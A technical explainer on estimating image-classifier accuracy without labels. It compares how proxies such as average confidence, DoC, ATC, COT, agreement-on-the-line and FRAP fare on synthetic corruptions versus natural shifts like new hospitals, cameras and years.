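# Synthetic image corruptions versus natural shifts as tests of label-free accuracy proxies

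## Estimating accuracy without labels, and the two kinds of test data

A label-free accuracy proxy, or "proxy" for short, is a number computed from a trained classifier and a set of unlabelled images. It is used to estimate the classifier's accuracy on those images or to identify the most accurate of several classifiers. For example, a classifier gives each image a probability for every class, and a simple proxy called average confidence is the mean of each image's highest probability. Researchers have tuned and tested many proxies on images that a program has altered with noise, blur or fog, but users mostly face other changes, such as a new hospital, a new camera site or a later year.

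*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Google mammography classifier on scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The classifier would have recalled 6.3% of the women scanned on an older Hologic machine for further tests, and 10.9% of those scanned on the same manufacturer's newer machine. The rise could reflect more cancers or more false alarms, and only later diagnoses can show which. The team had up to 39 months of follow-up for these scans. When it then ran the classifier silently at 12 sites in and around London, it had no such outcomes after two weeks, so it used the recall rate as a crude label-free proxy for accuracy. At one service the classifier's recall rate was 11.3%, against 3.8% for the first human reader, and the team reset the decision threshold.

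Such changes are routine. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) name replaced scanners and updated image-processing software as typical causes, and note that the classifier's maker often controls neither. A hospital in this position has a trained classifier, labelled scans from the old machine and unlabelled scans from the new one. It wants to know how often the classifier is right on the new scans and, if it has several classifiers, which to use.

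### The problem, and four ways the new data can differ

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark that runs ten proxies on 29 shifted datasets, set the problem out formally. Three things are given: a classifier f with fixed parameters, labelled validation data from the source (the distribution that supplied the training data), and n unlabelled inputs x₁, …, xₙ from the target (the new distribution). The unknown is the accuracy on the target,

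acc(f) = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where 1[·] equals 1 when the prediction matches the true label yᵢ and 0 when it does not. Everything in the formula is available except the labels. The output is either an estimate of acc(f) itself or a score that only has to rise and fall with it. A score of the latter sort is enough for ranking, and most proxies supply no more than that.

Some methods also use several labelled datasets. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes these methods as training a predictor of accuracy on pairs, each made up of a summary of one dataset's shift and the model's true accuracy on that dataset. The labelled datasets used to train the predictor are the fitting shifts, and the datasets that researchers hold back to judge the finished proxy are the test shifts.

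Unlabelled images cannot determine a model's accuracy without an assumption about how the target data differ from the source data. Researchers usually describe these differences in terms of the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose that night pictures make up 10% of the photographs from a park's old wildlife cameras and 40% of those from its new ones, and that the correct label for a given picture doesn't depend on which camera took it. If a classifier is right on 90% of daytime pictures and 60% of night pictures, its accuracy falls from 87% to 78%. Provided that night pictures from the two sets of cameras are alike, the park can work this out without new labels by counting each labelled night picture four times and each labelled daytime picture two-thirds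 of a time. This method, called importance weighting, needs at least some labelled night pictures. Methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that P(Y|X) does not change, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

Concept shift breaks that assumption, because the same image now has a different label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the example of an international project in which health centres use slightly different grading scales, or some employ senior radiologists and others trainees. The classifier's accuracy then differs between centres even if the scans and predictions are identical. A proxy that depends only on the model and the unlabelled scans would give the same value for each centre.

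Label shift changes the class frequencies and leaves the images within each class alike. The test data in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* show how far the frequencies can move: 36 of 78 masses were malignant at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory, and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. Imagine a classifier that recognises 90% of malignant masses and 70% of benign ones everywhere. It would be right on about 75% of the Emory cases and 90% of the iCAD cases, with no change in its skill at either task. (The real sites are not a pure case, since the patients' ages differed too.)

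Subpopulation shift changes the mix of groups within the data. In a standard example, researchers use CelebA, a collection of face photographs, to train a classifier to detect blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training data are women, and the researchers then test the classifier on blond men. More broadly, the term also covers groups that were absent from training, such as the patients of a hospital that contributed no scans. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021), a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice, calls that case domain generalization.

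A single target can combine several of these shifts. A newly placed wildlife camera brings different light and vegetation, which is covariate shift, and a different mix of animals, which is label shift.

### Corrupted copies of labelled images

To test a proxy, a researcher needs labeled target data, with the labels withheld from the proxy until the end. The easiest way to get such data is to corrupt images that already have labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Given a photograph of a frog, for example, their program adds noise at the lowest of five strengths, or severities, and saves the result as a lightly compressed JPEG that keeps the label "frog". It repeats this at the other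 four severities, then moves on to the next type of corruption.

ImageNet-C, the resulting dataset, has 15 main corruption types in four families: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corruptions in total. Where possible, the functions vary their effect from image to image, so the fog, for example, differs between photographs. Applying the same procedure to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) gives CIFAR-10-C.

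Hendrycks and Dietterich built these sets to measure how well classifiers handle corrupted images. They did not want anyone to train on them, and warned that researchers who fit a model directly to these corruption types will overestimate its robustness. For tuning, they supplied four extra types, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Later work on proxies often uses all 19 types, including these four, as test data. The warning applies to proxies as well, since tuning a proxy on one kind of blur also helps it on other kinds.

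Corruption sets had almost everything researchers needed to test proxies. Applying nineteen corruption types at five severities to 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images produces 95 shifted test sets, with 950,000 labelled images in total, without further annotation. Varying the severity spreads a classifier's accuracy from nearly intact to very poor, and a correlation needs that spread. Every set also contains the same underlying photographs, so any fall in accuracy comes from the corruption and not from harder photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue for tests on real data in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, but they grant that synthetic shifts are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image. When Yu and colleagues surveyed earlier work on predicting accuracy, corruption sets were its most common test data.

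Each corrupted copy in CIFAR-10-C keeps the label of its original, so the full dataset has exactly the same class frequencies as CIFAR-10 and contains no label shift. It also contains no change in labelling policy, because no new annotators are involved. Reusing the labels assumes that the object remains recognisable. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", and at the upper end the label may describe the original photograph better than the copy.

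### Data from other hospitals, cameras and years

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the dataset uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. A natural shift therefore requires new images and, for a test, new labels, which can be expensive. The Camelyon17 data in WILDS come from a collection of 1,000 whole-slide images of lymph-node tissue, and pathologists have outlined the tumours in only 50 of them.

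Each of the ten WILDS datasets records where its examples came from, such as the hospital, camera, year or user. Koh and colleagues used this information to put examples from different origins into the training and test data. Three of the image datasets are used repeatedly to test accuracy proxies.

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Shifted validation images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
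| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour in a patch of tissue | 302,436 from three hospitals | 34,904 from a fourth hospital | 85,054 from a fifth hospital |
| iWildCam | 182 classes of wildlife photograph, one of them "empty" | 129,809 from 243 cameras | 14,961 from 32 other cameras | 42,791 from 48 other cameras |
| FMoW | 62 types of building or land use in satellite images | 76,863 from 2002–2013 | 19,915 from 2013–2016 | 22,108 from 2016–2018 |

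For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues cut the 50 annotated slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. Each patch is labelled by whether its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. They picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. The main visible difference between hospitals is how their laboratories stain the tissue. They also balanced every split to half tumour and half normal tissue, which makes accuracy easier to interpret but removes the label shift that a real move between hospitals would probably bring.

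iWildCam keeps it. Koh and colleagues assigned whole cameras at random to training, validation or test, and each camera has its own background and its own habitual animals. About a third of the photographs show no animal at all, and this share too varies from camera to camera. To show what accuracy would be without the shift, the dataset includes further photographs from the training cameras, taken on other days.

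FMoW combines two shifts, one in time and one in region. The data are split by year, so a classifier must recognise buildings in images taken after its training period, at locations it has not seen. All five world regions appear in every split, but Africa and Oceania contribute far fewer images than the others, so Koh and colleagues report accuracy for the worst region as well as the average.

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift lowered performance substantially, and moved several candidates without such a drop to an appendix. The WILDS datasets are therefore not a random sample of real shifts. A proxy that lowers its accuracy estimate whenever images look unfamiliar would do well on them, but it would raise false alarms at a hospital whose new scanner changes the images without reducing accuracy.

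Reproduced test sets are meant to have the smallest natural shift possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to collect ImageNet's validation data a second time. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, during a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same task as the original annotators, which was to select the images that show a given class from a grid of 48 candidates. At least ten workers judged each image. The share of workers who selected an image is its selection frequency, which the team used to draw three versions of the new set, ImageNet-V2, with 10,000 images each. One version matched the selection frequencies of the original as closely as possible, another required a frequency of at least 0.7, and the last took the ten most-selected images per class. All three contain correctly labelled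 Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 classes, but relative to the original set, the classifiers' average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the matched version and rose by 2.1 points on the most-selected one. The team built CIFAR-10.1, a new test set of about 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, using the same idea.

Recht and colleagues note that corrupted images differ from the originals by a visible change that someone chose and can describe, while it remains unclear which properties of the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 make them harder.

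"Natural" thus covers shifts whose causes have little in common except that nobody edited the images. Yu and colleagues sort their datasets by artistic style, background, camera location, time, region, demographics, laboratory batch and manner of collection. Taori and colleagues also count ImageNet-A as natural, although its makers kept only photographs that a particular classifier had got wrong, and the images a hospital receives are not selected that way. Sketches of ImageNet's classes are unmodified images too. The boundary between natural and synthetic is also unclear, since Waterbirds, a common test of subpopulation shift, is half-synthetic by Yu and colleagues' own description. An average over "natural shifts" therefore depends heavily on which shifts it includes.

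### Keeping score

Three measures appear throughout this literature, and they can give conflicting results for the same proxy. Suppose a hospital tries four models on scans from its new machine, and someone later obtains the labels. All figures are percentages.

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate by proxy A | Estimate by proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 96 | 84 |
| 2 | 88 | 95 | 86 |
| 3 | 86 | 94 | 90 |
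| 4 | 40 | 71 | 50 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, regardless of sign. Proxy A misses by 6, 7, 8 and 31 points, so its MAE is 13. Proxy B misses by 6, 2, 4 and 10 points, so its MAE is 5.5. MAE makes sense only for proxies that output an accuracy, so a regression must first convert scores on any other scale.

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, compares only the order. Rank the models by true accuracy and again by the proxy, call the difference between a model's two ranks d, and compute

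ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Proxy A orders the four models perfectly, so its ρ is 1. Proxy B swaps models 1 and 3, each of which is two ranks out of place, and with n = 4 this gives 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

R-squared (R²), the coefficient of determination, measures how closely a plot of true accuracy against the proxy follows a straight line. It is the share of the variation in accuracy that the best-fitting line accounts for. Proxy A's estimates lie exactly on a line, so its R² is 1 despite the large errors. Proxy B's R² is 0.96, almost entirely because it correctly gives model 4 a low estimate.

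Which proxy is better depends on the hospital's question. A picks the right model, but it would also estimate 71% accuracy for a model whose true accuracy is 40%. B gives closer estimates but picks model 3, which is four points less accurate than the best model. R² doesn't reveal either fault. Yu and colleagues prefer ρ for this reason, and in one of their experiments a few weak models pushed R² up to 0.912 while ρ was only 0.475. R² also ignores direction, so a proxy that falls as accuracy rises can score just as high as one that rises with it. But ρ ignores the size of accuracy differences, so it treats a swap in rank between two nearly equal models like a swap between a good model and a useless one.

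The hospital's two questions also correspond to two experimental designs, which *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls dataset-centric and model-centric. The dataset-centric design tests one model on many datasets, and the proxy should track the model's accuracy across them. The model-centric design tests many models on one dataset, and the proxy should rank the models by accuracy.

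A proxy that tracks one model's accuracy across test sets may not rank different models correctly. If a single model is always ten points too confident, its average confidence can still fall in step with its accuracy as the fog thickens. Overconfidence varies across a pool of models, so an overconfident model can rank above a more accurate one. The mix of models in the pool matters for the same reason. Yu and colleagues note that some earlier studies computed correlations only among models of one architecture and mostly got values above 0.95. They mix architectures, using 109 for the ImageNet datasets, because a user choosing among available models would face such a mixture.

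Synthetic corruptions suit the dataset-centric design because they easily supply dozens of shifted datasets for a single model. Camelyon17, a natural shift, has only five hospitals. Three are used for training, which leaves two points, too few for a meaningful correlation. Yu and colleagues therefore use the model-centric design, testing proxies with 90 models on one target hospital. Comparing a dataset-centric result on CIFAR-10-C with a model-centric result on Camelyon17 changes both the images and the question, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the images.

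## What the main proxies compute and where they were first tested

Most proxies are computed from a classifier's prediction matrix, which has one row per unlabelled image and one column per class. Each row holds the class probabilities for one image. Deng and colleagues group proxies by whether they measure confidence (how close each row is to certainty), dispersity (how evenly the predictions spread over the classes), or both. Other proxies compare several models, alter the images, or use the network's internal features. Each proxy relies on its own assumption about how the quantity it measures varies with accuracy.

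### Confidence

Average confidence (AC) is the simplest proxy:

AC = (1/n) · Σ maxⱼ pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives class j for image i. It needs only the model and the target images, and its value serves directly as the accuracy estimate. The estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the target, which means that it is correct on 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and likewise at every other level. Neural networks are often overconfident, so many researchers first apply temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw outputs, called logits, by a single number, which they choose on labelled source data to bring confidence into line with accuracy there. The step changes the confidences but not the predicted classes, and the correction may not carry over to the target.

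Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which allows for some overconfidence:

DoC = AC(source) − AC(target)

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − DoC.

The model now only has to be overconfident by the same amount on the source and the target, rather than calibrated. The following example, with invented percentages, shows how much this condition matters.

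| | Source | Blurred source images | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 92 | 80 | 91 |
| DoC's accuracy estimate | (known) | 78 | 89 |
| True accuracy | 90 | 77 | 70 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 2 | 3 | 21 |

On the blurred images, confidence falls by 12 points, so DoC predicts 78% accuracy and is off by one point. At the new hospital, confidence falls by only one point, so DoC predicts 89%. That is 19 points too high, because the model makes many new mistakes with full confidence.

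The name DoC covers two methods. Guillory and colleagues recommend fitting a linear regression on labelled shifted datasets to estimate how much accuracy changes with each point of confidence. They call the plain subtraction above DoC-Feat. Later papers usually test DoC-Feat under the name DoC, since it needs no labelled shifted data. The regression would not help in the example. Fitted to the blurred images, where accuracy fell by 13 points and confidence by 12, it would predict 88.9% accuracy for the hospital. No single slope fits both the blurred images and the hospital, where accuracy fell by 20 points and confidence by only one.

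Average thresholded confidence (ATC) replaces the average with a count. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give each image a score s(x), which is either its confidence or its negative entropy, Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, a measure of certainty that uses the whole row. On labelled source data they choose the threshold t for which

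share of source images with s(x) < t = share of source images that the model gets wrong.

ATC estimates the target error as the share of target images with s(x) < t. If source accuracy is 90%, t is the score that 90% of source images exceed. If 78% of the blurred images exceed t, ATC estimates 78% accuracy.

The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the source, some mistakes lie above it and some correct answers below it, and the method sets t so that the two groups are equally large. It follows that, on any target,

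estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share (wrong, above t) − share (right, below t).

ATC is therefore exact when high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct answers are equally common on the target too. Suppose that 21% of scans at the invented hospital are high-confidence mistakes and 2% are low-confidence correct answers. ATC would then estimate 89% accuracy when the true accuracy is 70%, the same error as DoC's.

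Garg and colleagues prove that no proxy can work under every shift, but they describe a simple task on which ATC does work. Each example has one feature that determines the label and another that usually, but not always, points to the same label. The classifier uses both features and makes mistakes only when the unreliable one points to the wrong label. If the target contains more of these misleading examples but they are otherwise unchanged, the threshold set on the source data still gives the right accuracy. If the reliable feature takes values nearer the class boundary than in the source, ATC overestimates accuracy.

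On two-class tasks such as Camelyon17, ATC gives the same estimate whether it uses confidence or negative entropy, because both rank the images identically. Temperature scaling also preserves this ranking, so it cannot change the estimate.

### How predictions spread over the classes

A classifier that fails on new images often assigns most of them to a few classes, and confidence scores cannot register this. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) therefore uses the nuclear norm of the prediction matrix P, which is the sum of its singular values. These measure how far the matrix extends in independent directions, so the sum grows when the model uses many classes and when it is certain about each image. Dividing by the largest possible value makes test sets of different sizes comparable:

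score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n).

With ten classes, a model that is certain about every image and predicts each class equally often scores 1. A model that is just as certain but puts every image in one class scores 1/√10, or about 0.32. A model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image scores 0.1.

A high score thus requires balanced classes in the target data. For example, a classifier that always gave the correct class a probability of 1 would have 100% accuracy on both sets of breast masses from the previous section. But it would score 1.00 on the Duke data, where about half of the masses were malignant, and 0.75 on the iCAD data, where nearly all were.

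MaNo, another score based on the prediction matrix, first normalises the model's outputs in a way meant to limit the effect of overconfident ones. It then raises every entry to a power, averages the results and takes the corresponding root. Each image contributes separately, so the score does not depend on how the predictions spread over the classes. Its assumption, that predictions are mostly correct for images far from the boundary between classes, is closer to that of the confidence scores.

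Feature dispersion uses the network's features, the numbers that its last hidden layer passes to the classification layer. It groups the target images by predicted class and measures how far the groups lie apart:

score = log [ Σⱼ mⱼ · ‖μⱼ − μ‖² / (k − 1) ],

where mⱼ is the number of images in group j, μⱼ is the group's mean feature vector and μ is the mean over all images. The assumption is that clearly separated groups are also correct groups. A model that separated scans cleanly by type of scanner, and mistook that for disease, would score well.

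Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, make the assumption about class frequencies explicit. AC in effect accepts each image's predicted class and counts 1 minus the confidence as the expected error. Confidence optimal transport (COT) instead assigns labels to the images in the same proportions as in the source data. Giving image i the label j adds 1 − pᵢⱼ to a total, and the method finds the assignment with the lowest total. The estimated error is that total divided by the number of images.

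Suppose a model gives class A a probability of 0.9 for each of four images. AC estimates an error of 10%. If half of the source labels are A and half are B, COT has to assign two of the images to B. It counts an error of 0.9 for each of those two and 0.1 for each of the others, so it estimates an average error of 50%. This estimate is correct if two of the images belong to B, but far too high if all four belong to A. COT's estimate is never lower than AC's, which Lu and colleagues consider an advantage because AC usually underestimates error.

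A variant called COTT adds a threshold, as ATC does. It sets the threshold so that the share of source images with costs at or above it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target images with costs at or above the same threshold. This makes the estimate less sensitive to a few very high costs.

Both versions assume that the class frequencies do not change. Lu and colleagues argue that most natural shifts nearly satisfy this assumption, but the frequencies differed greatly between the breast-mass sites. Lu and colleagues also report that COTT overestimates the error on CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of online comments, because of label shift. Corrupted copies satisfy the assumption exactly, and so does Camelyon17, because Koh and colleagues balanced its classes. COT can also miss errors when the frequencies stay the same. If a model mistakes as many benign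 masses for malignant as malignant masses for benign, its predicted frequencies remain correct, and COT gives the same estimate as AC.

### Agreement between models

Two networks with the same design and training data, but different random seeds, disagree on some images. Generalised disagreement equality (GDE) takes the rate of disagreement as the error estimate:

estimated error = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f′(xᵢ)].

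GDE requires a second training run, and it also assumes that the models' combined predictions are calibrated. It can overestimate accuracy when both networks make the same mistake. For example, if both mistake a staining artefact for a tumour, they agree, and GDE counts the image as correct.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement in a way that tolerates shared mistakes. Earlier research had found that, on many shifts, a plot of models' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives nearly a straight line. Finding that line takes target labels. Baek and colleagues discovered that the agreement between pairs of models often follows almost the same line, and agreement needs no labels. Their method, ALine-S, has three steps:

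1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the source images and on the target images.
2. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its inverse stretches the scale near 0 and 1, which makes the points lie closer to a line.
3. Estimate each model's target accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

On FMoW's satellite images, for instance, the agreement line had a = 0.954 and b = −0.121, so a model with 60% source accuracy would get an estimated target accuracy of 54.8%. The line through the true accuracies, with a = 0.952 and b = −0.163, gives 53.1%.

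ALine-S ranks models exactly as their source accuracies do whenever a is positive, because it applies the same increasing function to each. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others. For every pair of models h and h′ it sets up the equation

average of Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · [average of Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)],

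where the averages run over h and h′. It then solves all the equations together for the unknown target accuracies, which takes at least three models. A user with only one model can substitute versions saved during its training. In tests of this, Baek and colleagues got average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

Unlike the other proxies, this one can be checked without labels. If the agreement values do not lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either. R² for agreement was above 0.97 on six of the eight main shifts, but only 0.23 on Camelyon17 and 0.42 on iWildCam. The check relies on an observed pattern that nobody has proved in general and that is specific to neural networks. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, the agreement line and the accuracy line had different slopes.

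### Altered images, gradients, energies and distances

Neighbourhood invariance measures how consistently a model classifies slightly altered copies of an image. The method makes several copies of each target image, for instance by cropping or shifting colours, and records the largest share that the model puts in the same class. The score is the average of this share over all images. The assumption is that stable predictions are right and easily changed ones are wrong, so a model that consistently reads a hospital's marker as disease would score highly even when that reading is wrong.

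Rotation prediction also alters the images, turning each by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A small classifier added to the main model predicts the rotation from that model's features. Its accuracy can be measured on any target dataset because the applied rotation is known. If the features can no longer be used to predict rotation, the proxy assumes they no longer support the main task either.

GdScore measures how strongly the target images would push the model to change. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, first give every target image a provisional label: the predicted class if the confidence is above 0.5, and a random class otherwise. They then compute the usual training loss L on these labels, and the score is the size of its gradient with respect to the weights ω of the classification layer:

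GdScore = ‖∇L(ω)‖ₚ, with p = 0.3.

A large gradient is meant to indicate low accuracy. For a single image, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the provisional label. Random labels make this difference large, while a confident prediction, right or wrong, makes it small. Xie and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that mistakes fall mostly on low-confidence images. ProjNorm, an older related method that takes much longer to run, trains a reference model on the target images with the original model's predictions as labels, then measures how much its weights differ from the original model's.

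Meta-distribution energy (MDE) condenses each image's logits zᵢⱼ into an energy, Eᵢ = −log Σⱼ exp(zᵢⱼ), which is generally higher for less confident predictions. It then compares the energies across the dataset:

MDE = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log [ exp(Eᵢ) / Σₗ exp(Eₗ) ].

A regression fitted on labelled shifts converts MDE into an accuracy estimate. Adding the same amount to every energy leaves MDE unchanged, so for a given number of images it reflects how much the energies vary, not how high they are. The method assumes that this variation has the same relationship to accuracy on the target as on the shifts used for fitting.

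Some proxies measure the distance between source and target features without using the model's predictions. Guillory and colleagues test several of them. Their version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the two mean feature vectors, and the Fréchet distance also compares how the features vary around their means. Another method trains a classifier to tell source images from target images and computes 2 · (1 − 2 · error), which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no errors. All of these need a regression to turn distance into accuracy, and they assume that a greater distance means a greater loss of accuracy. A change of scanner that shifted the features without reducing accuracy would contradict that assumption.

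### A foundation model as a second opinion

Nearly all of these proxies rely on evidence from the model under test or from others trained on the same data, so they miss confident mistakes that the models share. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) presents Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), which uses CLIP or SigLIP as an outside reference. These large public models match images to text, so they can classify images from the class names alone.

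CLIP's raw similarity scores give nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so FRAP first rescales them with a temperature. It picks the temperature that brings CLIP's predictions closest to those of the tested model on the unlabelled target images. Then it mixes the two sets of predictions for each image:

p_mix = α · p_model + (1 − α) · p_reference,

where α is the model's confidence divided by the sum of both confidences. The image's score is Σⱼ p_model,ⱼ · p_mix,ⱼ, which is high if the model and the mixture favour the same class. A threshold from labelled source data, set as in ATC, turns the scores into an error estimate.

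To see the effect on a confident mistake, suppose the tested model gives class A a probability of 0.9 in a two-class task. If the reference gives A 0.8, the score is 0.78. If the reference gives A only 0.2, the score is 0.56, and a threshold between the two scores would flag the image. AC, DoC and ATC would treat both cases alike. The method relies on the reference being right often enough where the tested model is wrong.

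The results show this dependence on the reference. With CLIP as the reference, FRAP had an MAE of 2.1 on the re-collected CIFAR-10 test set, against 7.0 for the best earlier proxy, but 12.4 on handwritten digits, against 2.0 for DoC. Over all 18 groups of test data, FRAP averaged 6.5 and COTT 6.7. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with a reference that output random probabilities, the average MAE rose only to 8.1, still slightly below ATC's 8.5. Much of FRAP's performance on these test sets therefore does not come from information CLIP provides about the images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by how well the foundation model generalises, but they did not test it on hospital data, where that limit would matter most.

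### The original test sets

The table shows where six of these methods were first tested. BREEDS, which appears in four rows, consists of four datasets that merge ImageNet's classes into broader ones. It tests subpopulation shift. For example, a model might learn "dog" from golden retrievers and then be tested on huskies.

| Method and paper | Year | Test data | Corrupted share of the test sets | Models |
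|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC, Guillory and colleagues | 2021 | ImageNet-C; ImageNet-V2, video frames, artistic renditions, sketches, ImageNet-A | 19 of 26 (73%), with severities merged | 12 models of several architectures, with a separate regression for each |
| ATC, Garg and colleagues | 2022 | Corrupted and new test sets for CIFAR and ImageNet; digits; FMoW, RxRx1, Amazon, CivilComments; BREEDS | 380 of 418 (91%) outside BREEDS | One model at a time |
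| ALine, Baek and colleagues | 2022 | CIFAR-10 with fog, snow or saturation; CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, ImageNet-V2; FMoW, RxRx1, Camelyon17, iWildCam | 3 of 10 (30%) in the main comparison | Mixed architectures, over 150 models on most shifts |
| COT and COTT, Lu and colleagues | 2023 | Corrupted and new test sets for CIFAR and ImageNet; Camelyon17, RxRx1, Amazon, CivilComments; BREEDS | Over 90% outside BREEDS | One architecture per dataset |
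| GdScore, Xie and colleagues | 2024 | Four corruption benchmarks; BREEDS with corrupted images; Office-31, Office-Home, Camelyon17 | 8 of 11 benchmarks (73%) | Three architectures, each scored separately |
| FRAP, Li and colleagues | 2026 | Corrupted and new test sets for CIFAR and ImageNet; digits; FMoW; BREEDS | 380 of 396 (96%) outside BREEDS | One or two architectures per dataset, with errors averaged |

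The shares are not strictly comparable because the papers divide their data differently. Garg and colleagues, for example, count each corruption at each severity as a separate dataset. A high share of corrupted sets matters less when a paper reports natural shifts separately, as theirs does for CIFAR and ImageNet. Their BREEDS results are harder to interpret because each average covers 95 corrupted sets and only four natural ones.

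ATC's tests on WILDS included FMoW, RxRx1 (cell images from different laboratory batches) and two text datasets, Amazon reviews and CivilComments. They did not include Camelyon17, which tests models on new hospitals, or iWildCam, which tests them on new wildlife cameras. These are the two datasets on which Baek and colleagues later found no agreement line.

GdScore's tests included Camelyon17, but with only three data points per network. Seven of the nine proxies in that comparison have a perfect average rank correlation there, and every correlation for a single network is either 1 or 0.5, the only absolute values possible with three points. With so few points, agreement among seven proxies is weak evidence for any of them.

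Xie and colleagues also used corruptions to set up the method, comparing values of p on three corruption benchmarks and no natural shift. The method uses a confidence cut-off of 0.5, and they tried ten values for it on CIFAR-10-C and on Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects from different sources. R² stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 on CIFAR-10-C but ranged from 0.11 to 0.69 on Office-31. Tuning the cut-off on CIFAR-10-C alone would have given little reason to avoid 0.8, which produced an R² of 0.96 there and 0.11 on Office-31.

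Testing practice has changed little since. FRAP's tests resemble those used for ATC four years earlier, with a slightly larger share of corruptions and FMoW as the only WILDS dataset kept from ATC's tests. Li and colleagues classify CIFAR-100's ordinary test set as one of the natural-shift groups, although it contains no shift.

Most of these tests are also dataset-centric, meaning they evaluate one model or one architecture across many datasets. The exception is Baek and colleagues, who evaluate large pools of models with different architectures on each shift.

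## Fitting a proxy on corrupted images and applying it to other images

Testing one model on many labelled datasets can show whether a proxy falls as accuracy falls. With enough datasets, a researcher can also fit a line that converts the proxy's value into an accuracy, and a hospital could then use that line to estimate its classifier's accuracy. But few real labelled datasets share the classes of a given training set, so researchers have usually fitted the line to synthetic shifts and hoped that it would hold for other images.

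### Many altered copies of one dataset

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, set out this design. They treat a whole dataset as a single training example. Its input is a numerical summary of the images, and its label is the classifier's accuracy on them. Their experiment on photographs works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, to recognise 12 kinds of object, such as birds, buses and dogs.
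2. Take COCO's validation images as a "seed" set. They come from the same distribution as the training images, but the classifier has not trained on them.
3. Make an altered copy of the whole seed set. Cut out each object along the outline that COCO supplies and paste it onto a random patch of another photograph. Then apply three of six alterations (contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and translation), with a random strength for each image.
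4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the copy, using the original labels, and the copy's distance from the training data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to get 1,600 copies, and fit a regression from distance to accuracy on 1,000 of them. The other 600 serve for validation.

The distance in step 4 is the Fréchet distance between the classifier's features on the two sets of images:

FD = ‖μₛ − μ‖² + Tr(Σₛ + Σ − 2(ΣₛΣ)^½).

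Here μₛ and Σₛ are the mean and covariance of the features on the training images, μ and Σ are those of the altered copy, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μₛ − μ)² + (σₛ − σ)², where σ is the standard deviation. If an alteration changes the feature's mean by 2 and its standard deviation by 0.5, the distance is 4.25. The calculation doesn't use the labels.

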